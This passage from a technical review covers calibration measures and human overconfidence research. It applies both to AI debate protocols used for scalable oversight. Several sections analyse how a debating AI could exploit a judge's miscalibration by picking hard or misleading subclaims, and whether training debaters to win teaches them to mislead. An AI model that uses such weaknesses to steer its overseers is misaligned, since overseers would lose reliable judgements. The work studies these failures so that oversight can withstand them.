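Relabelling each probability separately requires many subclaims at every value. A common alternative estimates only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and works on the log-odds scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln(p/(1-p))$:

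$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p'$ is the corrected probability. A value of $b$ between 0 and 1 pulls probabilities towards the middle, which corrects overconfidence, and a value above 1 spreads them out. The number $a$ corrects a lean towards yes or no. Logistic regression estimates both, and Siegert lists it among the methods that avoid overfitting small samples. Judge B's record gives $a$ = 0.18 and $b$ = 0.69. With these values, the formula reproduces the corrections to 0.90 and 0.40. It also corrects probabilities B has never stated, such as 0.8, which would become about 0.76.

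The regression needs a record of stated probabilities on subclaims with known answers, drawn from the same kinds of argument as the subclaims to be corrected. The stated probabilities must vary. Judge A's do not, so A's record could not determine $b$. Stated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log-odds and need separate treatment. Even with a hundred subclaims, the estimate of $b$ is imprecise. If B's subclaims are independent, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.96, which barely excludes 1, the value that would leave the spread of B's probabilities unchanged. Four times as many subclaims would narrow the interval to about 0.55 to 0.83.

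### How small samples and categories distort calibration error

Chance alone produces some calibration error. Suppose another judge also says 0.95 for 60 subclaims and 0.3 for 40, and is perfectly calibrated in the long run. In a sample of this size, the proportions that turn out to be true will rarely be exactly 0.95 and 0.3, so the measured calibration error will average about 0.0026, nearly half of B's 0.0055.

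More categories make this worse. If a perfectly calibrated judge spread 100 subclaims over ten stated probabilities (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), the measured calibration error would average about 0.017. In the extreme case, where a judge never states the same probability twice, each category holds one subclaim, the share of true subclaims in it is 0 or 1, and even a judge with no skill gets the maximum resolution.

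Researchers in machine learning usually report a related figure, the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins and average the absolute gap between each bin's mean stated probability and the share of its predictions that were true, weighting each bin by its size. Judge B's is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, tested a version based on squared gaps. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence levels resembled those of an image classifier, with 200 predictions in 15 bins of equal width. Across a million simulations, the estimated error was systematically large, although the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

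Bins that are too wide can hide calibration error. If a judge's 0.81s are true 89% of the time and the 0.89s are true 81% of the time, a single bin for everything between 0.8 and 0.9 can show no error. The best number of bins therefore grows with the sample size. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased results than bins of equal width. They also proposed adding bins for as long as the share of true claims still rises from each bin to the next.

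In the standard version of Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, small samples make calibration error look too large and outcome variance too small, and can push resolution either way. No method removes these biases completely. In *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, Ferro and Fricker (2012) reduced them but showed that an unbiased version is impossible. *V-ECE* (2026) develops another approach for machine learning, which estimates the relabelling on one part of the data and measures how much it improves the score on the rest. A poor relabelling makes the estimated calibration error too low, so this method is less likely to find miscalibration in a judge who has none.

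### Yates's covariance form

Yates proposed a decomposition that needs no categories, which suits judges who use the full range of probabilities. It writes the Brier score as

$$\text{Var}(o)+\text{Var}(p)+(\bar p-\bar o)^2-2\,\text{Cov}(p,o)$$

The first term is again the outcome variance. The second is the variance of the judge's stated probabilities, and the third is the squared difference between the average stated probability and the share of subclaims that are true. The covariance in the last term equals the outcome variance multiplied by the difference between the average probability given to true subclaims and the average given to false ones.

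For Judge B the sum is 0.21 + 0.1014 + 0.0001 − 0.156 = 0.1555. B's average stated probability is 0.69, very close to the proportion of subclaims that are true, 0.70, so B has almost no overall lean towards yes or no. Murphy's calibration error does not show this overall lean separately. B gives true subclaims an average probability of 0.80 and false ones 0.43.

In Yates's own study, 38 students and academics in Michigan gave probabilities for 20 college basketball games, of which the home team won 13. Only nine participants scored better than they would have by giving the home team a 0.65 chance in every game. On average, they put the home team's chances about 14 percentage points too low, and their probabilities for a home win were only 0.074 higher in games the home team won than in games it lost. Their forecasts varied about ten times as much as that difference required, and the extra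 variation was noise that worsened their scores. Participants tended to answer near 0.5 when they felt they knew little about a game, but their ratings of their own knowledge had almost no correlation with their accuracy.

Yates warned that a judge should reduce the variation in the stated probabilities only if the covariance stays the same, since a judge who always states the same probability has a covariance of zero. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, rearranges the terms so that each is zero only when the aspect of the forecasts it measures is perfect. One of the new terms is the squared difference between the standard deviations of the probabilities and of the outcomes. Reducing this term by itself can also be a mistake. Relabelling B's 0.95 and 0.3 as 0.90 and 0.40 improves the total score, but it also makes the probabilities less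 spread out, which raises the term from 0.020 to 0.046.

### Measures that use only the order

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures how well a judge ranks true subclaims above false ones. To draw the curve, one accepts every subclaim to which the judge gave a probability at or above some threshold, plots the share of true subclaims accepted against the share of false ones accepted, and repeats this for every threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, Judge B accepts 54 of the 70 true subclaims (77%) and 6 of the 30 false ones (20%).

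The area is the chance that a randomly chosen true subclaim has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.79 for B, 0.5 for A and 0 for C, who ranks every false subclaim above every true one. Changing the probabilities without changing their order leaves the area the same, so B has 0.79 before and after correction. The measure needs no categories and, unlike resolution, shows whether a judge tends to rank true subclaims above or below false ones. But a judge who said 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 0.95 and 0.3 would have the same area.

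A second version of the curve, called type 2, measures how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. It suits the format in which a judge chooses an answer and then states a confidence in it. Suppose B chooses "true" 60 times with a confidence of 0.95 and is right 54 times, and chooses "false" 40 times with a confidence of 0.7 and is right 24 times. The area under the type 2 curve is the chance that B gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, again counting ties as half. For B, this area is 0.71.

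The ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones is hard to separate from knowledge of the subject. Somebody who guesses every answer is right only by luck and can't know which answers are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recommend a measure called meta-d′ to deal with this. It comes from signal detection theory, which represents the evidence for two possible answers as two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′, and a larger d′ means more accurate choices. The theory predicts how well an ideal judge with a given d′ could separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal judge would need to separate them as well as the real person does. If meta-d′ is 70% of d′, about 30% of the evidence behind the choices has been lost by the time the person states a confidence.

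Researchers have criticised this ratio, but *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compares it with other measures and finds none clearly better. It is less clear that the ratio works for arguments, because Fleming and Lau assume that all the questions are about equally difficult, and the subclaims of an argument may range from a date anyone can look up to a disputed point of statistics.

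### Which part a debate needs

If a judge's probabilities are used only to decide where to look for a flaw, their order is all that matters. Someone who checks a subclaim that B gave 0.3 will find it false 60% of the time, compared with 30% for a subclaim picked at random. Relabelling B's probabilities makes no difference, and Judge A cannot help. In prover-estimator debate the prover decides where to look, but a developer might similarly use a judge's confidence to decide which answers need a second opinion. Sending an expert the 40 answers B was less confident in would cover 16 of B's 22 mistakes. This use depends on the ability that the type 2 area measures.

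Combining probabilities also requires calibration. Suppose an argument has ten independent steps, all of them necessary, and B gives each one 0.95. Multiplying these gives the argument a probability of 0.60. The corrected value of 0.90 per step gives only 0.35, and no measure based only on the order of the judgements could detect this error.

If a judge's stated probability stands in for the correct answer in the final check of prover-estimator debate, the judge needs both calibration and resolution. Suppose the debaters can recognise the 60 subclaims to which B gave 0.95, and the estimator accurately gives one of them 0.90. The prover calls this too high. Judge A reports 0.7, so the prover earns 0.20, nearly 13 times the honest payoff of 1/64 in the earlier example with ρ = 4 and two rounds. A is calibrated over all 100 subclaims but is 0.20 too low on this group. If the estimator instead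 says 0.7, it is also 0.20 too low, but A's report matches it and the prover earns nothing for spotting the error. If the check uses B's corrected probability of 0.90 instead of A's report, the accurate estimator loses nothing on average and the inaccurate one loses 0.20.

A judge who is calibrated on every group of subclaims that the debaters can tell apart must have about as much resolution as the debaters. The same is true of the estimator in the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In the example of ten subclaims with one hidden falsehood, the estimator can give each subclaim 0.9 and be calibrated with no resolution. But if the prover could narrow the falsehood down to two subclaims, the estimator would need to give those two 0.5 and the other eight 1.

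Doubly-efficient debate is stricter, because the verifier checks one question at a time. Suppose 90% of raters would say yes to one question and 50% to another, and a debater states 0.7 for both. The errors average to zero, but the debater would lose a challenge on either question. Relabelling 0.7 as another probability could not correct both answers, since both would get the same new value.

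## How well calibrated people are, and why they appear overconfident

People usually state probabilities that are too extreme when they answer general knowledge questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe typical results in the choice format. People are right about 60% of the time when they state a probability of 0.70, about 75% of the time when they state 0.90, and about 80% of the time when they say they are certain.

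In a survey, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) subtracted the percentage of questions each respondent got right from their confidence score. About one in five respondents had a difference within 5 points of zero, and the overconfident outnumbered the underconfident by almost five to one. Being within 5 points is a strict standard for a short quiz, because with ten questions one lucky guess changes the score by 10 points. But luck alone would not make so many more people overconfident than underconfident.

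People are most overconfident on hard questions. In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* (1977), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported overconfidence on sets of questions of which people got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfidence on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. According to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), many regard it as the main finding of calibration research. If hard questions do make people overconfident, a debater could exploit a judge just by steering the debate towards hard subclaims. But psychologists disagree about the causes, and some think much of the apparent overconfidence comes from how researchers choose questions and analyse the answers.

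### Biased search for evidence

Koriat and colleagues proposed that people choose an answer and then search their memories for reasons to support it, overlooking reasons against it. In their experiments, people who wrote down reasons for and against each answer before choosing stated more realistic probabilities. Writing down one reason after choosing helped only if the reason went against the choice. People had little evidence to search through, producing only about three reasons on average even when told to list every one they could think of.

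If a biased search for supporting evidence were the main cause of overconfidence, people should be overconfident on easy questions too. Juslin and colleagues ask whether people are supposed to start searching for contrary evidence instead once they get more than 75% right. They looked for a study in which people answered randomly chosen questions, got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident, and found none. A small bias could still exist, hidden by other errors that push people towards underconfidence on easy questions. But a biased search cannot by itself explain why overconfidence disappears or reverses on those questions.

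### Unrepresentative questions

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) argues that people may appear overconfident because of the questions they are asked. On this account, someone who can't remember the populations of two German cities relies on a cue, such as whether either city has a team in the Bundesliga, the top football league. When only one of a pair of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants had a team, that city was the larger 91% of the time. A person who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team, state a confidence of about 0.91, and be right about 91% of the time on pairs drawn at random.

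But quiz writers like surprising facts, so they are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everybody gets wrong, than whether Berlin or Rome is. The usual cues fail more often on such questions than in everyday life, but people remain just as confident in those cues.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. The first had 50 general knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. For the second, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs.

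| | General knowledge | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Answers that were right | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Overconfidence | 13.8 points | −0.9 points |

The curve for the general knowledge questions resembled those in the 1982 review by Lichtenstein and colleagues. On the city pairs, the students were right about their overall accuracy, but they were underconfident at the low end of the scale and overconfident at the high end. Warning half the students about overconfidence had no detectable effect on it, and offering a prize for the best performance slightly increased overconfidence. A second experiment, with 97 new students and new city pairs, gave similar results. Overconfidence was about 15 points on the general knowledge questions and 2 to 4 points on the random city pairs.

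Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the city pairs were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the difference. Gigerenzer and colleagues had picked out 50 city pairs that were as difficult as the general knowledge questions, and the students were about as overconfident on these as on general knowledge. This rules out the subject matter as the cause, but not difficulty, because the 50 pairs were both hard and specially selected. Griffin and Tversky also asked people to compare American states on voting rates and education levels. People got about half of these comparisons right and were overconfident, although the researchers had not picked the questions to mislead them.

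Juslin and colleagues reviewed results from 130 groups of people. In 35 of the groups, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. In the rest, researchers had selected the questions. Average confidence was 73% with both kinds of question, but people got 72% of the random questions right and only 64% of the selected ones. Overconfidence was therefore 1 point on the random questions and 9 points on the selected ones. When Juslin and colleagues compared equally hard sets, with about 65% right answers, overconfidence was 5 points on the random sets and 10 points on the selected ones. So selection seems to increase overconfidence even when difficulty is the same, but people were also somewhat overconfident on hard questions drawn at random. The comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

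Nationality did not explain the gap. More of the random sets came from Sweden and more of the other sets from the United States, but the gap appeared among both Swedish and non-Swedish participants. Other researchers have found differences between Asian and American participants. Juslin and colleagues thought it was unknown whether these differences came from different ways of using the probability scale or from something deeper.

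### Random error

People usually appear underconfident in experiments where researchers work out the probability the evidence warrants and average people's estimates of it. They usually appear overconfident in calibration experiments, where researchers group people's judgements by stated probability and count how often they are right. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) showed that random error in people's estimates can produce both patterns.

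A hypothetical judge considers 800 subclaims, and her private beliefs about them are perfectly calibrated. She gives 200 of them a probability of 0.3, 400 a probability of 0.5 and 200 a probability of 0.7. The probability she states is 0.2 below her belief a quarter of the time, 0.2 above it a quarter of the time, and equal to it otherwise. These errors are unrelated to whether the subclaim is true. On average, her record looks like this:

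| Stated probability | Her beliefs about these subclaims | Number | Number true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 at 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 100 at 0.3, 100 at 0.5 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 50 at 0.3, 200 at 0.5, 50 at 0.7 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 100 at 0.5, 100 at 0.7 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 50 at 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |

This judge looks badly overconfident, although she has no bias. She believed every subclaim she rated 0.9 to a degree of 0.7 and overstated it, so only 70% of them are true. If we convert her answers to the choice format and let her guess when she says 0.5, her average confidence is 65% and 57.5% of her answers are right, which makes her appear overconfident by 7.5 points.

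The same kind of error produces underconfidence near the ends of the scale. Suppose the judge also has 100 subclaims that she believes, correctly, have a 0.95 chance of being true. She can't state a probability above 1, so she says 0.75 for 25 of them, 0.95 for 50 and 1 for 25. Her average is about 0.91, so a researcher who knew that the evidence warranted 0.95 would call her underconfident. She would still look overconfident to a researcher who checked only the 25 she called certain, because one or two of those can be expected to be false.

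The errors in this example have a variance of 0.02, the same figure that Juslin and colleagues got when they fitted a model with random error to people's answers from their own laboratory. The model had only one adjustable number but closely matched the calibration curve for almost 40,000 answers. Random error is therefore large enough to explain why the curve is too flat when researchers draw questions at random. The close fit doesn't prove that people have no bias, because a biased judge could produce a similar curve. Random error also can't explain why people get fewer questions right when researchers select the questions instead of drawing them at random, while average confidence stays at 73%.

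Juslin and colleagues warn that the problem is worse when people use the whole scale from 0 to 1, as they naturally would for subclaims. On that scale, the effects of random error look exactly like overconfidence. Somebody who has to act on the judge's 0.9 should treat it as 0.70 whether the cause is random error or bias. But if the errors are independent each time, asking her again and averaging her answers would reduce them, while a bias would remain.

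### How much of the hard-easy effect is an artefact

Random error also helps produce the hard-easy effect, because the choice format limits the mistakes people can make. Confidence can only range from 0.5 to 1, so people can't be underconfident on average when they get half the answers right, or overconfident when they get them all right. In the extreme case, somebody who picks confidences at random in that range will average 0.75 on every set, which is 25 points overconfident if they get half the answers right and 25 points underconfident if they get them all right.

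Luck has a similar effect. Suppose two people are each 75% confident and would each get 75% right in the long run. On a short quiz, one gets 80% right and the other 70%. The quiz looks easy for the lucky one, who appears 5 points underconfident, and hard for the unlucky one, who appears 5 points overconfident. Luck shifts both measures because the researcher has used the same score to calculate difficulty and overconfidence. Joshua Klayman and colleagues remedied this in 1999 by measuring difficulty on half the questions and overconfidence on the other half.

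Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's results for both problems. The table below gives the overconfidence they would predict for a set of questions where people get half the answers right and for one where they get them all right. Negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| Data | Half right | All right |
|---|---|---|
| Selected questions, uncorrected | 20 points | −17 points |
| Random questions, uncorrected | 12 points | −14 points |
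| Their own random questions, corrected for the ends of the scale | 8 points | −12 points |
| The same, also corrected for luck | 3 points | −6 points |

After both corrections, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Juslin and colleagues advise caution about the final figures, since each correction rests on assumptions and errors could build up. They also applied the corrections only to results from randomly selected questions, so the figures don't show how much of the effect would remain on questions chosen to be misleading.

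In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) worked out mathematically when the hard-easy effect occurs and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of right answers, so it falls as questions get easier unless confidence rises just as fast. Confidence could rise that fast only if people knew exactly how hard each set of questions was for them. The effect is therefore poor evidence for any particular explanation of overconfidence, but it can still do harm. Whatever the cause, a judge whose confidence averages 0.75 on every set is overconfident where 60% of the answers are right and underconfident where 90% are.

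### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that psychologists have called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes they got five answers right but got three. Overplacement is thinking you did better relative to others than you did. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. For instance, if people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, it will probably be too narrow. In experiments, such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

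Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes the students got 0.71 answers right on average and thought they had got 1.50. On the easy ones they got 8.86 right and thought they had got 8.64. On the medium quizzes their estimates were almost exactly right. Overplacement showed the opposite pattern, with students tending to think they had done worse than others on hard quizzes and better than others on easy ones.

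Moore and Healy explain overestimation and overplacement without assuming that people flatter themselves. A student who expected to get five questions right, but feels after a hard quiz that they got only one, knows that this feeling could be mistaken. A sensible estimate is between one and five, which is usually too high after a hard quiz. The student knows even less about how others did, and so guesses that the others' scores were even closer to five. Moore and Healy say that their theory does little to explain when people will be overprecise.

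Overprecision is the form of overconfidence that matters for a probability given to a single subclaim. Moore and Healy point out that it can't be separated from overestimation here, because a person who is too sure that one answer is right also overestimates their own performance. The two can be separated if a judge is asked how many of 50 subclaims they judged correctly. Overplacement could affect whether a judge defers to a colleague who disagrees.

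Juslin and colleagues report that people are more overconfident when they give ranges than when they give probabilities for stated answers. On this evidence, it is safer to ask a judge for the probability that a drug cuts deaths by at least 10% than for a range that is 90% likely to contain the effect.

### Subclaims chosen because they are hard

In a debate, an opponent may choose a subclaim because people find it hard. If the statistical critique is right, difficulty alone should add little to a judge's overconfidence. After both of Juslin and colleagues' corrections, overconfidence was about 3 percentage points (0.03) on questions that people got right half the time. That is still about twice the honest payoff of 1/64 in the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, so it could matter if the prover can foresee which way the judge will lean. The part of the hard-easy effect that comes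 from the ends of the scale also matters here, even though it is an artefact to a psychologist looking for bias, because the prover's payoff depends on the number the judge states.

If overconfidence comes from a biased search for evidence, it should depend more on whether the judge thinks of reasons against the subclaim than on who chose the subclaim. A debate in which somebody argues the other side should then produce less overconfidence than a quiz. Prover-estimator debate might not have this advantage, because the estimator responds with probabilities and doesn't have to give the judge reasons against the subclaim.

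When the judge's error is random, the result depends on whether the prover chooses a subclaim before or after seeing her answer. Suppose the 800 stated probabilities in the table replace the estimator's, and an accurate oracle gives the final answer. The prover can then pick a subclaim stated at 0.9, call that too high and earn 0.20 on average. If the judge instead answers last, the prover has to choose without knowing what her error will be. Her answers average 0.7 on subclaims she believes to degree 0.7, so an accurate estimator loses nothing on average. The prover can then exploit her errors only near the ends of the scale. For example, her answers average about 0.91 on subclaims with a 0.95 chance of being true, so a prover who calls 0.95 too high gains nearly 0.04.

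The most worrying prediction from Gigerenzer and colleagues' account of unrepresentative questions is that a prover could make a judge overconfident by learning which subclaims mislead people and choosing those. The researchers illustrate their account with a wine taster whose friend gives him a bottle if he can guess where the grapes grew. The friend sometimes picks an untypical wine to test him. The taster bases his confidence on what he knows about wines in general, so he is right less often than his confidence implies. Similarly, if a prover chose misleading subclaims, like the prover in the earlier example that picked a technical subclaim every time, the judge would stay about as confident but be right less often. The closest thing to an experiment on this is the study of city pairs, in which students were neither overconfident nor underconfident on average over all 300 pairs, but were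 clearly overconfident on the 50 that the researchers chose for their difficulty.

The wine taster knows about his friend's habit, so he expects to guess right less often than his confidence in each wine suggests. The Konstanz students seemed to reason the same way. After each block of 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right. On the general knowledge questions their estimates averaged about 25, close to the true figure of about 26, although their confidence in the individual answers implied about 33. But on the random city pairs they estimated about 27 and had got about 36 right. They apparently expected to get about half right on any quiz, so their estimates were accurate only when the questions were as tricky as they were used to. If judges with the same habit estimated how many subclaims in a batch they had got right, and their probabilities were lowered to match, they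 would doubt an honest prover's subclaims too much and might still not doubt a dishonest prover's enough.

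## Confidence of human judges in AI debate experiments

A few researchers have asked people to judge debates and say how confident they are in their verdicts, whereas the Konstanz students answered quiz questions without anyone trying to persuade them. The researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. In two experiments, people were better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, but both experiments measured confidence in the whole answer, not in the subclaims.

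### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each session covered one claim, such as that pregnant women with coronavirus are at increased risk of severe illness. The judge first said whether the claim was true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of argument followed. In consultancy, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o argued for one side and the judge replied after each round. In debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite sides. The models could quote from both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judge could not look at the sources directly. After the last round, the judge gave a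 new verdict and confidence.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 68 | 51 |
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Brier score before the arguments | 0.266 | 0.272 |
| Brier score after the arguments | 0.335 | 0.231 |
| Correct verdicts after the arguments | about 60% | 70.1% |

Consultancy made the judges' scores worse, and the judges were markedly overconfident when they stated high confidence. This would be expected if a single adviser can argue persuasively for either side. For example, if a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time and always persuades the judge to accept the assigned answer with a confidence of 0.85, half of the verdicts are wrong and the Brier score is about 0.37.

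The improvement after debate fits the theory that people are overconfident because they overlook reasons against their answer. Two language models that classified the arguments found conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates, compared with 43% to 56% of the consultancies. But the experiment did not test whether this evidence caused the improvement.

### What a score of 0.231 means

The score after debate is lower than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always saying 0.5. This comparison assumes that the score is the usual one, with correct verdicts coded as 1 and wrong ones as 0, and that judges used the scale as a probability. The scale started at 0, not at 50 as is usual when people choose between two answers. A judge who is guessing might give a confidence of 20, meaning "not very sure". Read as a probability, 20 means that the verdict is probably wrong, and such guesses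 score 0.34 on average instead of 0.25. Some of the apparent miscalibration could therefore come from the scale.

A tougher benchmark is a judge who knows only how often people are right after a debate. Since 70.1% of the verdicts were correct, giving a confidence of 0.70 every time would have scored 0.21, better than the judges' 0.231. In Murphy's terms, the calibration error exceeded the resolution by about 0.021. Resolution cannot be negative, so the calibration error was at least that large, which corresponds to a typical gap of at least about 15 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The same calculation for consultancy, where judges did much worse, gives a gap of at least 31 points. With only 51 judges, chance could explain the small margin by which judges fell short of the constant after debate, but not the margin after consultancy.

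The comparison between the two protocols is also weakened because Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges at random. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for debate, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' scores before the arguments were no better than those in consultancy, so they did not know more about COVID-19. But because of this selection and their practice at the task, they may have been better at weighing what an adviser told them, which could explain part of the difference between the protocols.

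Mainstream judges were right 15.2 percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy, and sceptical judges 4.7 points more often. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it may not mean that debate helps some people more than others. After debate, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Rahman and colleagues report in their abstract that debate had an advantage of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change. But they write in an appendix that only language models judged the climate claims, so the results for human judges appear to cover only COVID-19.

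The experiment also bears on the proposal by Buhl and colleagues to have an AI imitate human judges in most debates. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of each judge, including age, politics and views on COVID-19, and asked it to judge the same claims. After debate, these imitations were right 77% to 79% of the time, more often than the people. But they agreed with the people's verdicts only 66% of the time, compared with about 61% expected from two judges with these accuracies whose mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a description agreed with people slightly more often, at 68%. A developer who had measured people's calibration therefore could not assume that such an imitation had the same faults.

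### Earlier experiments with reading comprehension

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a passage and argued over a hard comprehension question about it. The judge had not read it and saw only the arguments and the short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, in which they questioned a single consultant. They could question the consultant for as long as they liked, with a penalty for each extra turn, so a dishonest consultant had to withstand persistent cross-examination. The debaters' only advantage in knowledge was one short text, and a larger advantage might produce different results.

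Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge was likely to prefer. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Human judges were up to 88% accurate, and their confidence was better calibrated with debate than with consultancy.

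Khan and colleagues also measured accuracy after rejecting verdicts below a confidence threshold. Verdicts from debate were more accurate than verdicts from consultancy at every threshold they tried. This is useful to a developer who can send doubtful cases elsewhere, but it does not show that debate makes people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. For example, verdicts after debate could be 90% accurate whether or not the judge is confident, while verdicts after consultancy are 85% accurate when the judge is confident and 60% accurate otherwise. Debate would then be more accurate at every threshold, even though judges' confidence would help identify mistakes only after consultancy.

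The result on persuasiveness is some evidence against the worry that training debaters to win will teach them to mislead judges. In these debates, optimising for a judge's approval helped the debater with the correct answer more than their opponent. But the question and possible answers were fixed in advance. A prover that writes the subclaims and picks the last one has more ways to exploit a judge than a debater who must defend a given answer.

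### From answers to subclaims

A judge can be well calibrated on answers but badly calibrated on the subclaims that support them. Suppose an answer is true exactly when two independent subclaims are both true. The judge gives each subclaim a probability of 0.7, and so gives the answer 0.49. In the long run, 49% of such answers are true, but the first subclaim is true 90% of the time and the second only 54%. The judge's errors cancel in the answer, but a prover could pick the second subclaim and exploit the judge's overestimate of 0.16.

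The proportion of true statements may also differ between these experiments and the subclaims of a debate. Rahman and colleagues gave their judges a balanced mixture of true and false claims, and in the experiment by Michael and colleagues each consultant had an even chance of defending the right answer. The subclaims in a debate may not be evenly split between true and false, so judges who are calibrated on a balanced mixture may not be calibrated on them.

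The calibration curves from the COVID-19 experiment also do not show whether judges accept statements too readily, because they group "true" and "false" verdicts together by confidence. Recoding the existing verdicts as probabilities that the claim is true, and redrawing the curves, could show this. For example, a verdict of "false" with a confidence of 80 would become a probability of 0.2.

### A test with language models in every role

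Prover-estimator debate produces probabilities for subclaims, and Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) implements it. The results show some of what a test with people would have to get right, but they are not evidence about people because all the participants were language models.

The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long reading passages. The prover first claimed that a particular answer was correct. When the debate had narrowed to a subclaim simple enough to check, a more capable model acted as the oracle, judging the subclaim several times and taking the majority verdict. The prover and the estimator both began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. After each round of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to lower its Brier score. Every fifth round, they also trained the prover, rewarding it for exposing errors in the estimator's probabilities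 and for reaching correct answers.

Calibration did not steadily improve. The estimator's Brier score moved away from some of its worst values early in training but kept fluctuating from round to round, and the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters had similar problems. The largest took four days to complete 120 training rounds.

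Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not only one of scale, because rewards that favour honesty in theory need not produce honesty in models that learn by gradual adjustment. Their experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. The prover barely changed, so it did not follow any incentive, good or bad. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave estimates close to 0.5 at every level even though it had access to the passage. The models seem to have been unable to do the task. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and they did not include any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment therefore does not show whether more capable models would learn to be calibrated or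 learn to exploit each other.

The estimator's task also differed from the one in the theory. The estimator was rewarded for its Brier score rather than through the payoffs of the game, and it gave a separate probability to each subclaim rather than to each combination of true and false subclaims.

Some of the difficulty came from the scoring. The program used the oracle's verdict on the last subclaim to label the subclaims above it as well. If the last subclaim was unrelated to the one above, the label was close to meaningless, and even a perfect estimator would have scored badly. In the runs without training, a few Brier scores of exactly zero came from cases in which the estimator had not given a valid probability. Guan and Hou recommend that future experiments start with subclaims that a program can check with certainty, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, and measure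 whether the subclaims support the main claim before training anything.

### A direct test with people

UK AISI has called for researchers to test how well prover-estimator debate works with human participants. It suggests that people take the roles that language models cannot yet perform, which would avoid the incoherent subclaims that Guan and Hou's small models produced. It also asks for experiments on how small input changes affect a protocol's result.

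To measure calibration on subclaims, such an experiment would need correct answers for the subclaims as well as for the main question. It could go as follows:

1. Experts who have read a source text write arguments for true and false answers, and divide each argument into subclaims. Other experts check each subclaim against the text without knowing which side it supports.
2. The researchers assign judges who have not read the text to different conditions at random.
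3. In some debates the researchers draw the final subclaim by lot. In others a prover chooses it, after studying how earlier judges did on similar subclaims.
4. The judge gives a probability from 0 to 1 that the subclaim is true, once before seeing any argument about it and once afterwards. Some judges see arguments for both sides, and some see only the prover's.
5. The judge also gives a probability for the main answer.

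The most important comparison is between subclaims chosen at random and subclaims chosen by the prover. If judges who say 0.8 are right about 80% of the time in the first group but only 60% of the time in the second, the prover has found a weakness that an ordinary calibration test would miss. Comparing the two kinds of argument in step 4 would show whether judges need to hear an argument against the subclaim, which prover-estimator debate does not guarantee. The last step would show how often errors on subclaims cancel out in the answer.

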